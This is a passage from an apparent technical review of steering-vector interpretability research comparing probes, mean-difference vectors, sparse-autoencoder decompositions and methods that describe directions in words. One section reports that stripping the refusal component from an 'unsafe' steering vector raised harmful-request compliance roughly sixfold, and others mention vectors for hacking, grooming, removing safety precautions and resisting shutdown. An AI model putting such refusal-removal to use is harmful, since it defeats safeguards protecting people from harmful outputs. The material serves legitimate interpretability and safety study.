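For both concepts in every model, the best steering directions were closer to the mean difference than the best probes were. The mean difference was a much worse probe than the best ones, with AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.89. Sadeghi and Becker repeated the test at ten layers of each model and found the same order in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, although the two sets of best directions overlapped in four of the 59. They also tried rotating activations towards the direction instead of adding it. Rotation could produce the same side effect in four of six cases, and the order held in all four.

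The best direction for steering is less certain. In the main experiment, the sentiment probe used up to 120 words of a review, while steering used a prompt with only the first 24 words and a closing phrase. When both used the same text, the advantage of an intermediate direction disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and fell from 56% to 31% in Qwen. For truthfulness in Gemma, using the same text cut the mean difference's steering effect by two thirds, making it weaker than even the direction at λ = τ. The mean difference is therefore a reasonable default for steering, but not always the best choice.

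A simple formula predicts most of the results. If the output responds only to the part of a push that lies along Δμ, then at a fixed side effect

effect of w / effect of Δμ ≈ (a(w) / a(Δμ)) × cos(w, Δμ)

where a is the strength at which each direction uses up the allowed side effect. Directions at the probe end of the series had cosines of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference, and the limit let researchers push them only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard. The formula therefore predicts that they steer weakly. Across the 14 directions its predictions had correlations of 0.91 to 1.00 with the measured effects. It was too low for sentiment in LLaMA and Qwen, where the component perpendicular to the mean difference also steered.

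The detection and steering directions for one concept, built from the same activations in the same model, have cosines of 0.25 to 0.46. These values are useful for comparison because the directions differ only in purpose, so the gap can't come from different data or from noise between separate samples.

The best probe sometimes steers almost as well as the mean difference. This was true in Qwen and Gemma for a third concept, whether the model would fail to answer a factual question correctly. All these results come from single directions in three models, and the truthfulness directions were built and tested on questions from one dataset.

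### Carrying directions to another model

Researchers must also adjust probes and steering vectors differently when transferring them between models. Suppose model B stores the first number from the worked example at twice the size. The steering vector must change from (5, 0.5) to (10, 0.5) to have the same effect in B, and the probe must change from (0.2, 2) to (0.1, 2) to give the same readings. The dot product of the two is still 2, but their cosine falls from 0.20 to 0.10.

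Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between the three models' activations on neutral text and used them to transfer each direction by the appropriate rule. Across 12 combinations of models and concepts, the transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probe. The transferred mean differences kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect, a smaller share than the corresponding probe kept in 11 of the 12 cases.

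This is a tendency rather than a firm result. Nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker set in advance, and all 12 came from the same three models. The maps also fitted texts about the concepts less well than neutral text, which may account for some of the loss in steering.

The cosine between two directions can be a poor guide to how they steer. The "unknown" direction steers a model towards admitting that it does not know an answer. After transfer from Qwen to Gemma, it had a cosine of −0.36 with Gemma's own version, yet it made Gemma decline to answer more often, not less as the negative cosine would predict. Among questions that Gemma had answered wrongly and inconsistently, the share it declined to answer rose by 7 percentage points, compared with 18 points for Gemma's own direction and 1 for a random one.

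### Why adding a probe is a type mismatch

Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, give a theoretical reason not to add a probe to an activation. A probe is a list of weights for turning activations into scores, so they call adding it to an activation a "type mismatch". Similarly, multiplying a price per kilo by a number of kilos gives a bill, but adding the two gives a number that depends on whether the shop uses kilos or grams.

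Their theory covers the last step of a language model, which turns the final activation λ (here a vector, not Sadeghi and Becker's setting) into a probability for each token y:

P(y) = exp(λ·γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ·γ(y′))

The sum runs over all tokens y′, and γ(y) is the output vector of token y. Every activation also has *dual coordinates*, which are the average of the output vectors weighted by their probabilities:

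φ(λ) = Σ P(y) γ(y)

*Dual steering* adds the probe β to these coordinates instead of to the activation:

φ(new λ) = φ(old λ) + tβ

It then finds the activation that has the new dual coordinates. For a small step ε, this means solving

Cov(γ) Δλ = εβ

where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the output vectors under the model's current predictions.

In this example, the prompt "He is my" has three possible next words, "mother", "father" and "friend", with invented probabilities. We assume that the words' output vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other, and that the probe for female versus male is the vector for "mother" minus the vector for "father". Both methods can make "mother" and "father" equally likely, but only one leaves the probability of "friend" unchanged.

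| | father | mother | friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 0.594 | 0.006 | 0.400 |
| Probe added to the activation | 0.115 | 0.115 | 0.770 |
| Probe added to the dual coordinates | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.400 |

Adding the probe to the activation makes "mother" about 10 times as likely and "father" about a tenth as likely, both relative to "friend". "Father" loses far more probability than "mother" gains, and the rest goes to "friend". In dual coordinates, all the probability that "father" loses goes to "mother".

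Park and colleagues prove that, among all activations with a given probe reading, dual steering finds the one whose predictions differ least from the original ones. It also changes everything apart from the concept as little as possible if the concept's probability depends only on the probe's reading and the model's predictions separate completely into the concept and everything else. Real probes rarely meet these two conditions exactly.

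Dual steering still did better in tests on Gemma-3-4B and an image-and-text model. For example, when the researchers steered Gemma from "maintain" to "maintains", ordinary addition temporarily gave a lot of probability to the unrelated word "to", but dual steering did not.

Ordinary addition often worked well when the direction was a mean difference between activations. This fits the theory, since the difference between two activations is a movement in activation space, so adding it involves no mismatch. However, Park and colleagues studied only the final layer, where the link between activations and probabilities is explicit. Researchers usually steer in the middle layers, where nobody has yet worked out the corresponding geometry.

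### Vectors that detect a concept and suppress it

The distinction between filters and patterns cannot explain every difference between detection and steering, because a mean-difference vector can itself steer the model away from the concept. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) built mean-difference vectors from the outputs of individual attention heads in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B. They tested five concepts, including truthfulness, refusal and the pursuit of wealth. Some vectors that detected a concept very well made the model express it less when added and more when subtracted.

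One vector in Qwen detected wealth-seeking with an AUROC of 0.97, but adding more of it made the model favour wealth-seeking answers less. Earlier studies had found that steering can have the opposite of the intended effect on some questions, but here the average effect across questions was reversed.

This reversal could happen if an attention head becomes active when a concept is already strong and then reduces it. Similarly, running sprinklers are a good sign that a building is on fire, but turning on more of them puts the fire out. Torop and colleagues do not test this explanation, but they show that the reversal begins inside the model, before it generates any text. After they added an inverted vector, heads in later layers that also detect the concept gave lower readings for it.

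These later readings can predict which way a vector will steer. Torop and colleagues selected 45 inverted and 45 ordinary vectors and correctly classified 82% of them by the sign of the average change in later readings. They then applied this check to *inference-time intervention*, a 2023 method that steers the heads that best detect a concept. Reversing the vectors classified as inverted improved the results by between 0.9% and 138% in 27 of 30 experiments, and the three failures were all in Qwen.

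The improvements suggest that inverted vectors are common enough to matter among the heads that researchers would choose for steering. The 45 examples do not show how common they are, because the researchers looked for the strongest cases. An inverted vector can have a cosine of 1 with the reference direction and still have the opposite of the effect its name implies.

### Effective vectors that are hard to read

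Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, tried to stop models from calling tools, such as a code interpreter, unnecessarily. Their models began each step of an answer with a heading such as "Reasoning" or "Code". The steering vector was the average activation at reasoning headings minus the average at tool headings. They compared this vector with other directions of the same length in Llama-3.1-70B, using 200 maths questions.

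| Direction | Detection score (AUROC) | Tool calls per question after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 1.000 | 1.235 |
| Mean difference adjusted for each number's variance | 0.961 | 0.405 |
| Mean difference | 0.945 | 0.235 |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 0.631 | 1.755 |
| Random | 0.614 | 1.680 |

The probe distinguished the headings perfectly, but steering with its direction left five times as many tool calls as steering with the mean difference. It worked only slightly better than steering with a random direction. Adjusting the mean difference for variance, which moves it towards a probe's direction, improved detection slightly but weakened steering, as in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments.

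In the same model, the mean difference was nearly perpendicular to the activations at tool headings. Because the probe separated the headings perfectly, Chen and colleagues conclude that the best direction for detecting them differs from the best for controlling tool use, rather than that the model has no linear representation of them. The mean difference also detected the headings well despite the small cosine, which is possible because uncentred activations share a large common component.

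Function vectors, such as the month-shift vectors, can steer a model to the right answer even when the *logit lens* rarely finds that answer. The logit lens runs a model's output step on activations from earlier layers to see whether the answer is already there. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested both methods on 12 tasks, such as naming a country's capital, in six models. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked but the lens found the answer in fewer than 10% of cases at every layer. The reverse happened in only three combinations. For capitals in one Llama model, steering reached 88% accuracy and the lens 6%.

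Part of the explanation is that the lens tests for the answer, while the vector represents the task. A vector that makes the model look up a capital doesn't have to contain "Paris". A more flexible, nonlinear probe recovered the answer in five of the 10 cases. Three of the other five involved naming an object's colour. These tasks have so few possible answers that a probe trained on scrambled labels did just as well, so the test could not show whether the colour was readable.

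Nadaf also compared vectors built from differently worded prompts for the same task. The cosine similarity between two vectors barely helped predict whether a vector built with one wording would work with the other. Once the task was known, it explained at most another 1.1% of the variation in accuracy. In one Llama model, thousands of pairs had cosines above 0.8 but transferred with less than 40% accuracy.

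### What a low cosine means for the name

A low cosine between a probe and a steering vector is not in itself evidence against either. Suppose a steering vector for honesty has a cosine of 0.2 with a reference direction. If the reference is a probe, that is only slightly below the range Sadeghi and Becker found for directions that differed only in purpose. If the reference is another steering vector from similar data, the same cosine is much more worrying.

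A researcher whose only reference for a steering vector is a probe can multiply the probe by the activation covariance and compare the steering vector with the resulting pattern. In the worked example, this raises the cosine from 0.20 to 1. The cosine is always 1 when the probe is a Fisher discriminant and the steering vector is a mean difference from the same texts, so the comparison is informative only if the two directions come from separate texts.

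A low cosine does not support the name either, since an unrelated vector would also have one. Calling a direction an honesty probe implies that it separates honest texts from dishonest ones, which can be tested on new labelled texts. If it is called an honesty steering vector, the claim is that adding it makes the model more honest, and this can only be tested by observing the model's behaviour. Passing one test may justify the name for that use alone. An inverted vector needs its sign flipped before it is used for steering.

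## Breaking a direction into labelled features

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) could suggest names for a direction, which researchers can then test. An SAE's dictionary contains thousands of directions, called features, many of which already have labels. A researcher could write a steering vector as a sum of a few features and read off their labels. An honesty vector, for example, might turn out to contain a little honesty, a lot of formality and some politeness. The method is hard to use because SAEs handle steering vectors badly and a feature's label may not describe its effect.

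### Encoding a steering vector

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation x into a list f of feature strengths, most of them zero, and the decoder turns the list back into an approximation of x:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, b_enc and b_dec are constants, and σ replaces negative numbers with zero. The direct method is to substitute a steering vector for x, rank the features by strength and read the labels of the strongest.

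Early attempts gave mixed results. In GPT-2 XL, Conmy and colleagues found that only some of the top features were relevant to the behaviour. Kharlapenko and colleagues rebuilt vectors from their features, but the copies were much worse than the originals at making a model translate English into Spanish.

Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, identified two reasons. They used 340 pairs of prompts to build a mean-difference vector in Gemma 2 2B for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction. They then encoded this vector and, for comparison, an all-zero vector.

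| Rank | Corrigibility vector: feature (strength) | Zero vector: feature (strength) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4888 (95.0) | 4888 (89.1) |
| 2 | 15603 (36.3) | 15603 (35.9) |
| 3 | 12695 (22.6) | 7589 (19.8) |
| 4 | 7589 (18.9) | 15471 (11.8) |
| 5 | 2350 (11.4) | 2350 (10.7) |

The zero vector's five features must come from the encoder's constants, because the vector itself has no content. Four of those five features also top the list for the corrigibility steering vector. A steering vector is much shorter than a normal activation, so the constants outweigh it.

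Lengthening the vector does not solve the problem. Normal activations share a large component that has a strongly negative reading along feature 4888. The encoder adds 86.2 to that reading, which keeps the feature near zero on most texts. A mean-difference vector lacks the shared component, so adding 86.2 makes the feature look active.

The other fault is that the encoder cannot give a feature a negative strength. A mean difference should contain some features in negative amounts, because some are more active on the texts without the concept. Among the features active on either group of corrigibility prompts, 51.2% were more active on the negative prompts. The encoder gives all of these a strength of zero, so about half of the relevant features can disappear from the list.

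A negative component can also show up as a positive amount of something else. Suppose that a dictionary has two features, slang at (1, 0) and legal language at (−0.8, 0.6), with a cosine of −0.8. A steering vector that only removes slang is (−1, 0). Leaving out the constants, and assuming that the encoder reads each feature along its own direction, the strengths are

slang: (−1 × 1) + (0 × 0) = −1, which becomes 0

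legal language: (−1 × −0.8) + (0 × 0.6) = 0.8

In the SAE's decomposition, the vector adds legal language and has nothing to do with slang. Mayne and colleagues found a real case of this. Feature 14004 was active on the negative corrigibility prompts, so the corrigibility vector pointed away from it. The decomposition instead included feature 3517, which has a cosine similarity of −0.82 with feature 14004 but was rarely active on either group of prompts.

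### Encoding texts instead

Mayne and colleagues suggest a way to avoid both faults, which is to encode the texts and subtract afterwards. Let f₁ and f₂ be the average feature strengths on texts with and without the concept. The decoder's constants cancel, so

W_dec (f₁ − f₂) ≈ v

The encoder now receives only normal activations, and f₁ − f₂ can be negative. However, the SAE makes errors on both groups of texts, and these errors can be large compared with a small difference between the groups.

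*SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* describes a comparison of three methods for breaking a refusal vector into features. The two strongest features from one method were the same as those found by gradient pursuit, which searches for a few dictionary directions whose sum comes close to the vector. A third algorithm also found these features when it was limited to two. This agreement makes it less likely that the features are an accident of one method, though two features may leave out much of the vector.

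A vector trained by gradient descent may have no texts to encode, but a researcher can instead encode the model's activations before and after steering. In an example from *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (2025), steering towards "service" barely changed the text because the model was already writing about service, but the share of active features related to service rose from 4.41% to 15.91%. A language model classified the features from their labels, so this method also depends on the labels being right.

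### What a feature's label describes

A feature's label usually comes from the texts on which the feature is most active, so the label describes what activates the feature. A steering vector is named for what it is supposed to cause, which may be quite different.

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) separately scored how each feature relates to the model's input and how it affects the output. For each feature, they used the logit lens to list the 20 tokens that its direction most promotes. To get the *input score*, they took the tokens that most activate the feature and calculated what share of them are also on this list. To get the *output score*, they strengthened the feature while the model read "In my experience," and measured how much more likely the highest-ranked token on the list became.

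In a test of 100 features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, high input scores were common in early layers and high output scores in late ones, but few features scored high on both. In the middle layers, where researchers often steer, both scores were usually low.

A feature for the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Steering strongly with it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature for "hair" had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

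Selecting features by output score improves steering, but by less than the two- to threefold improvement that Arad and colleagues report on AxBench, a steering benchmark. They compared their results with those other researchers had published for SAEs, but Arad and colleagues' own rerun without any selection also beat the published results. Compared with that rerun, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the AxBench score from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer (a factor of 1.9) and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another (a factor of 1.2).

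*Symbol concept dissociation in SAE steering* describes a Gemma model fine-tuned to adopt a personality specified by control values in the prompt. Some features responded to those values. When the author decomposed a direction that produced the behaviour, its largest components were almost entirely different features. A label such as "high extraversion" could be accurate for a feature that responds to the setting, even if that feature doesn't help make the replies extraverted.

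### One label at several strengths

Researchers often check a feature's label by steering with the feature at one strength. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) shows that this can miss how the effect changes at another strength. One feature in Gemma 2 2B was most active on texts in which the model stressed that it was an AI and compared itself with humans. Without steering, 97.2% of replies to three introspective questions contained such a disclaimer. Subtracting the feature at about a quarter of the typical activation's length reduced this to 61.1%, as the label would suggest. But the share of replies in which the model spoke as "we" also rose from 5.6% to 100%, which could not be predicted from the label, while the text remained as varied as normal.

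A similar feature in Qwen3-1.7B had a stranger effect. Adding more of it reduced disclaimers from 87.5% of replies to 34.4%, and the model began to describe itself as deep in contemplation. This example is weaker because only 12 of the 96 replies avoided repeated phrases and kept a varied vocabulary, though a standard check for broken text flagged none of the 96.

These switches may be rare. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened 50 Qwen features and found no other coherent example. However, the text had usually started to break down at the steering strengths where a switch might appear, so the screen could have missed some.

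Their work also raises a problem for reading a vector as a sum of features. They added three nearly perpendicular features at once in Gemma, each at the same strength. The model's replies to ordinary requests, such as one for a tomato soup recipe, broke down 58.3% of the time. Adding one of the three alone at that strength caused no breakdowns, and random directions of the same length as the sum caused them only 1.7% of the time. A researcher who tested only that feature might therefore not predict the effect of a steering vector that contains all three.

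In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three language models to test whether SAEs whose features are easy to label are also better for steering. They scored interpretability by having a judge model describe each feature from examples and then predict which new texts would activate it. For steering, another judge rated whether the steered text contained the concept, followed the instructions and read fluently.

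The interpretability and steering scores had a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.298. Leaving ties aside, the more interpretable SAE in a random pair was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and disappeared among those that used hundreds of features per token. It also disappeared when Wang and colleagues selected the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next token. The result shows that how well a label predicts when a feature will be active is a poor test of whether it describes the feature's effect. It does not show how often individual labels are wrong, because the comparison was between whole SAEs.

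### A test on 950 concepts

If steering vectors represent the concepts they are named after, decomposing them should often find features for those concepts. Shukla (2026), in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, tested this for 950 concepts from AxBench and a security benchmark, using four steering methods at five layers of Gemma 2 2B. The matching feature was among the top 20 for at most 0.4% of the concepts (about four). None of the 20 combinations of method and layer did significantly better than chance.

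In a dictionary of 16,384 features, a common size for this model, a random ranking would put the correct feature in the top 20 about 0.12% of the time, or for roughly one concept in 950. The best combination may therefore have found a few real matches, but it missed almost every concept.

The simplest explanation is that the vectors do not contain their concepts. When vectors computed directly from activations did seem to match features, most of those features were about formatting and syntax. We would expect this if the texts with and without a concept also differed in layout, and the vectors would then clearly contain off-target content.

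The vectors trained by gradient descent had the largest effects on behaviour, even though they were nearly perpendicular to the features for their concepts. Such effects need not come from one recognisable direction, since hundreds of perpendicular vectors can each make a model write code.

A faulty decomposition could also explain part of the result. If the encoder's constants determine the ranking, much the same features will rank highest for every concept, whatever the vectors contain. Encoding a zero vector would reveal this problem. Adding a known concept feature to a vector that lacks it would test whether the method can find that feature. However, encoder faults cannot explain why the gradient-trained vectors were nearly perpendicular to the concept features, because computing a cosine with a feature's direction does not involve the encoder.

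The remaining explanation is that the labels, or the features chosen to stand for the concepts, are wrong. AxBench pairs each of its concepts with an SAE feature. If that feature detects the concept but doesn't cause the model to produce it, there is no reason to expect a vector trained to produce the concept to point the same way. An SAE may also divide a concept among several features, so a vector could match the others and still fail the test. For the security concepts, there may be no suitable feature. Wehner and colleagues warn that an SAE is not guaranteed to contain the concept a researcher wants.

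Some independent evidence suggests that SAE features make a poor reference. *Finding features in transformers contrastive directions* describes perturbation tests in which pushes along SAE features, like pushes along random directions, had to be much larger than pushes along mean-difference directions to change a model's later activations. That is hard to explain if SAE features are the units the model uses and mean-difference directions are only rough mixtures of them.

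All three explanations probably contribute, but poor reference features best explain how a vector can steer strongly while matching nothing. A researcher could test this by repeating the comparison using only concept features with high output scores. If the labels are the main problem, the match rate should rise well above chance. Until then, failing to find the expected feature is weak evidence against a steering vector's name. If the comparison finds mostly formatting features, and a zero vector does not produce the same list, the result is more informative because it suggests a specific confound to look for in the texts.

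### Training an SAE on the differences

*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) avoids several of these problems by training a small SAE for each steering vector and naming the SAE's features by their effects. The experiments used two layers each of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, and two pairs of datasets. One pair contrasted biomedical questions and answers with general instructions, and the other contrasted severely unsafe replies with safe ones.

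The method has four steps.

1. *Pair the activations.* For each token in the positive texts, find the token in a batch of negative texts whose activation has the highest cosine with it, and subtract. The aim is to cancel what the two tokens have in common and leave the difference in context.
2. *Train the SAE.* It learns to rebuild these differences from only 16 directions, using about four at a time. The decoder has no constants, so each rebuilt difference is simply a sum of those directions.
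3. *Name each direction.* Steer the model with it on 10 instructions, then ask a judge model to compare the replies with unsteered ones and describe what changed.
4. *Rate and filter.* Steer on 128 new instructions and have a judge rate from 0 to 2 how well each reply fits the description. Keep directions that are relevant to the dataset and average above 1, then have several judges remove duplicates by majority vote.

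The SAE is trained only on differences between activations, so a steering vector is much closer to its normal input. Its feature strengths still can't be negative, but if the positive texts consistently contain less slang, the SAE can learn "less slang" as a separate direction. After rescaling, its reconstructions of the mean-difference vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the originals.

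The filter kept 36 of the 128 candidate directions across the eight combinations of dataset, model and layer. The "unsafe" vector in the middle layer of Llama contained directions for hacking, disinformation, avoiding detection and grooming victims, among others. It also contained one for saying that a request is illegal or prohibited.

Hiramatsu and colleagues checked whether the parts were more specific than the original vector by having a judge name the main change in each of 128 steered replies and measuring how similar these names were. In seven of the eight combinations, the average similarity was 0.14 to 0.24 for the original vector and 0.29 to 0.55 for its parts. The exception was the "unsafe" vector in Qwen's middle layer, which scored 0.50 because it mostly produced text about cyberattacks, so "cyberattacks" would have been a better name for it.

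Filtering accounts for some of this improvement, since it removes directions with inconsistent effects. When the researchers replaced the SAE's directions with randomly chosen activation differences and applied the same filter, only 13 passed instead of 36. These 13 were usually more consistent than the original vector but less consistent than the SAE's directions.

There is no single correct way to divide "unsafe" into parts, because the parts depend on the method and the size of the dictionary. Singular value decomposition, a simpler method than the SAE, finds the directions that account for most of the squared length of the differences. Its parts were about as consistent as the SAE's but had different meanings. In the later layer of Llama, for example, the SAE found parts for disruption, grooming, hacking and explosives, while singular value decomposition found only one, for the word "online".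 In Qwen's middle layer, increasing the dictionary from 16 directions to 128 raised the number of surviving parts from 7 to 33, many of them narrower.

### Removing refusal from an "unsafe" vector

Breaking a vector into labelled features is more convincing if removing a feature has the effect its label predicts. The "unsafe" vectors contained directions for refusing or withholding information, which should work against the rest of the vector. Hiramatsu and colleagues removed one such direction from each vector, rescaled the vector to its original length and tested the models on StrongREJECT, a benchmark that measures how far replies comply with harmful requests.

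| Model and layer | No steering | "Unsafe" vector | "Unsafe" vector without the refusal part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, middle | 0.018 | 0.057 | 0.352 |
| Qwen, later | 0.022 | 0.020 | 0.046 |
| Llama, middle | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.084 |
| Llama, later | 0.015 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

The original vectors barely increased compliance, and in three cases the score was slightly lower than without steering. Removing the refusal part of the vectors raised the score sixfold in the middle layer of both models. Retraining the SAE from a different random start gave similar results in that layer (0.373 and 0.106). In the later layers, the effect was small or absent.

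At least in the middle layers, the "unsafe" vector is better explained as containing two opposing effects than as noise, which the original scores alone might have suggested. The evidence would be stronger if the experiment had also removed parts unrelated to refusal as a control, because restoring the vector's length slightly strengthens everything that remains.

*Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders* also uses an SAE to clean up steering vectors. It keeps the features that best distinguish texts with the concept from texts without it, and builds the vector from activations rebuilt with those features. This can remove accidental variation between texts. It would probably not remove refusal from the "unsafe" vector, because the method keeps features that consistently differ between the two groups, even if they have the wrong effect. Denoising is therefore better suited to removing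 estimation noise than off-target content, which is better handled by naming the vector's parts by their effects.

Naming parts by their effects has its own weaknesses. Language models wrote the names, rated them and measured the consistency of the results, and no human checked their judgements. The steering used for naming and rating was also very strong, with an added vector 0.8 to 1 times as long as the average activation. That is close to the strength at which text broke down in Gangloff's experiments, and some of the steered replies were repetitive gibberish. A feature's effect can change with steering strength, so a name that fits at this strength may not fit at a lower one. A researcher who plans to steer more gently should repeat the naming and rating at the lower strength.

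## Describing a direction with words and example texts

An SAE can describe a direction only through the features in its dictionary. Other methods take a direction and return words, descriptions, or example passages, so a researcher doesn't have to choose a name or a dictionary first. These methods start from the vector itself, whereas neologism learning, which also leads to a description, starts from text the model writes while steered.

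### Tokens that a direction favours

The simplest output is a list of tokens. The *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, finds the tokens that a push along the direction makes the model more likely to write. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) sets out the calculation. It uses a matrix J that records how much the model's final activations change, on average, when an activation at the chosen layer changes slightly. The average covers many prompts, and both the current token and later ones. For a direction v, Jv is the average change in the final activations per unit of push. Leaving out some rescaling, a token w with output vector γ(w) has the score

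score(w) = γ(w) · Jv

The direction promotes the tokens with the highest scores and suppresses those with the lowest. The logit lens leaves out J, so it treats a direction from a middle layer as if it were already at the output.

Each token also has its own J-lens vector, which is the direction that most favours that token. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) therefore uses these vectors as the dictionary for gradient pursuit, which breaks the direction being interpreted into a few of them. Nobody has to label the vectors, because a token defines each one.

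Lists of single tokens can be hard to interpret. *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) applied the J-lens to a steering vector for calls to action. The top tokens included "captivating", "thrilling" and "insightful", which are common in advertisements, but a judge model identified the concept as uses of the word "show". For a vector trained to favour removing safety precautions, the list contained both "freedom" and "restrictions", and the judge chose the opposite attitude. J is also an average over prompts and describes only the effect of small pushes, so the list may be wrong for a particular prompt or for strong steering.

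### Searching existing text

*Corpus search* runs the model on a large collection of texts and returns the passages whose activations have the highest cosine similarity with the direction. It works for any direction, not only SAE features.

The results depend on what the collection contains. For the safety-precautions vector, the best match in 10 million tokens of web text was a passage about the Torah. Enlarging the collection improves the matches only slowly. When De Schamphelaere and colleagues searched for text to match ordinary activations, each doubling of the collection raised the best cosine similarity by about 0.025.

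In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) use an agent to search a database of 26 million activations from about 3,900 documents, each activation stored with its surrounding text. The agent finds the activations closest to a target vector, proposes a theme that their texts share, and averages some of the activations to make a direction for that theme. It then removes this direction from the target and searches again. It accepts the theme only if the theme disappears from the new results.

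They tested the method on activations averaged over legislative summaries and Wikipedia paragraphs, asking for five main concepts each time. A judge rated the agent as covering 1.9 times as much of the content as an SAE. The agent did poorly on the legislative summaries at first because the database contained few legal documents, but adding some fixed the problem. Repeated removal could also be useful for steering vectors, since a single search might find only the largest of several components.

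### Models that describe activations

*Activation Oracles*, such as the one that *Dreaming Vectors* used to find a vector for birds, answer questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made oracles by fine-tuning copies of the models they wanted to study. The oracle's prompt contains a question and a placeholder token for each vector. After the second layer, they add the vector v to the placeholder's activation h:

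h′ = h + |h| × v/|v|

The formula scales the vector to the same length as the activation it is added to. Training used about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a model's system prompt, yes-or-no questions such as whether a text is positive, and predictions of the words before or after the activations.

The oracles can also describe differences between activations. In one test, Karvonen and colleagues ran a prompt unrelated to the fine-tuning data through a model before and after fine-tuning, then subtracted the earlier activations from the later ones. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the oracle identified finance as the subject.

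A single steering vector gives an activation oracle little information. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, asked an oracle why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. Its answers scored 1.26 out of 5 when it received only the last activation and 2.10 when it received the last 50. It is also better to ask an open question, because asking whether a vector represents honesty introduces the label that the researcher was trying not to assume.

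A *natural-language autoencoder* (NLA) needs no question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together. The *verbaliser* turns an activation h into a description z, and the *reconstructor* R turns the description back into an activation. Training tries to minimise the average of

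|h − R(z)|²

The verbaliser and the reconstructor both learn first from summaries of texts, because an untrained verbaliser produces nonsense. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that let the reconstructor rebuild the activation. The finished NLAs recovered 60% to 80% of the variation between activations.

Editing a description can also produce a steering vector. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet about someone grabbing a carrot, the NLA's description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", made matching changes elsewhere in the description, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. Steering with the difference between the two outputs changed the rhyme as intended about half the time, which is evidence that the description had identified something the model used.

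### Writing text that activates a direction

De Schamphelaere and colleagues developed a method that writes examples instead of searching for them. Their *maximally-activating example metamodel* (MAEM) is a fine-tuned copy of the model under study. It takes a direction v and writes a short text x. The original model then processes this text without any steering, and the text's score is the highest cosine between v and the activation h at any of its tokens:

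s(v, x) = max over tokens t of cos(v, hₜ(x))

The MAEM, a copy of Qwen3.6-27B, first learned from 8 million pairs of directions and texts. Half of the directions were ordinary activations from English web text, and half came from an SAE. In the second stage, the MAEM wrote eight texts for each direction, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring texts more likely. Neither stage included steering vectors.

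For the calls-to-action vector, one of the MAEM's texts began "Inspiring details awaiting you! Discover the wave impact now!" This text is an example of a call to action, whereas an NLA would describe one. A MAEM can therefore illustrate a concept that has no convenient name.

On ordinary activations from new web text, a single MAEM text had an average cosine of 0.76 with the target after centring, compared with 0.57 for the best passage found by searching a 10-million-token corpus.

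### Picking a concept from ten candidates

De Schamphelaere and colleagues then tested whether these methods could identify what a steering vector was built to represent. For each vector, they gave a method's output to a judge model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had to choose the concept from ten candidates. The judge received eight texts from most methods, but only a short summary of the top ten tokens for the J-lens.

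They used two sets of vectors. The first had mean-difference vectors for 334 text concepts from AxBench, each built from 48 texts with the concept and 48 without it. The second had vectors for 119 behaviours, such as resisting shutdown. Each vector in this set was trained with gradient descent to make one kind of statement more likely than its opposite. For the second set, the candidates were five behaviours and their opposites, so the judge also had to get the sign right.

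| Texts shown to the judge | 334 AxBench concepts | 119 behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| MAEM | 95.8% | 83.7% |
| NLA | 92.8% | 85.7% |
| J-lens | 85.3% | 71.4% |
| Corpus search | 61.4% | 51.3% |
| Replies from the steered model | 85.6% | 86.8% |
| New labelled texts with the concept | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| Untrained copy given the vector | 19.5% | 13.2% |
| MAEM texts for a different vector | 0.0% | 4.0% |

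The differences between the MAEM and the NLA could easily be due to chance, but both did clearly better than the J-lens and corpus search. The last two rows are controls. Guessing would be right 10% of the time, and an untrained copy of the model did little better, so most of the gain over guessing came from training. When the judge received MAEM texts for the wrong vector, it usually named the concept the texts had come from.

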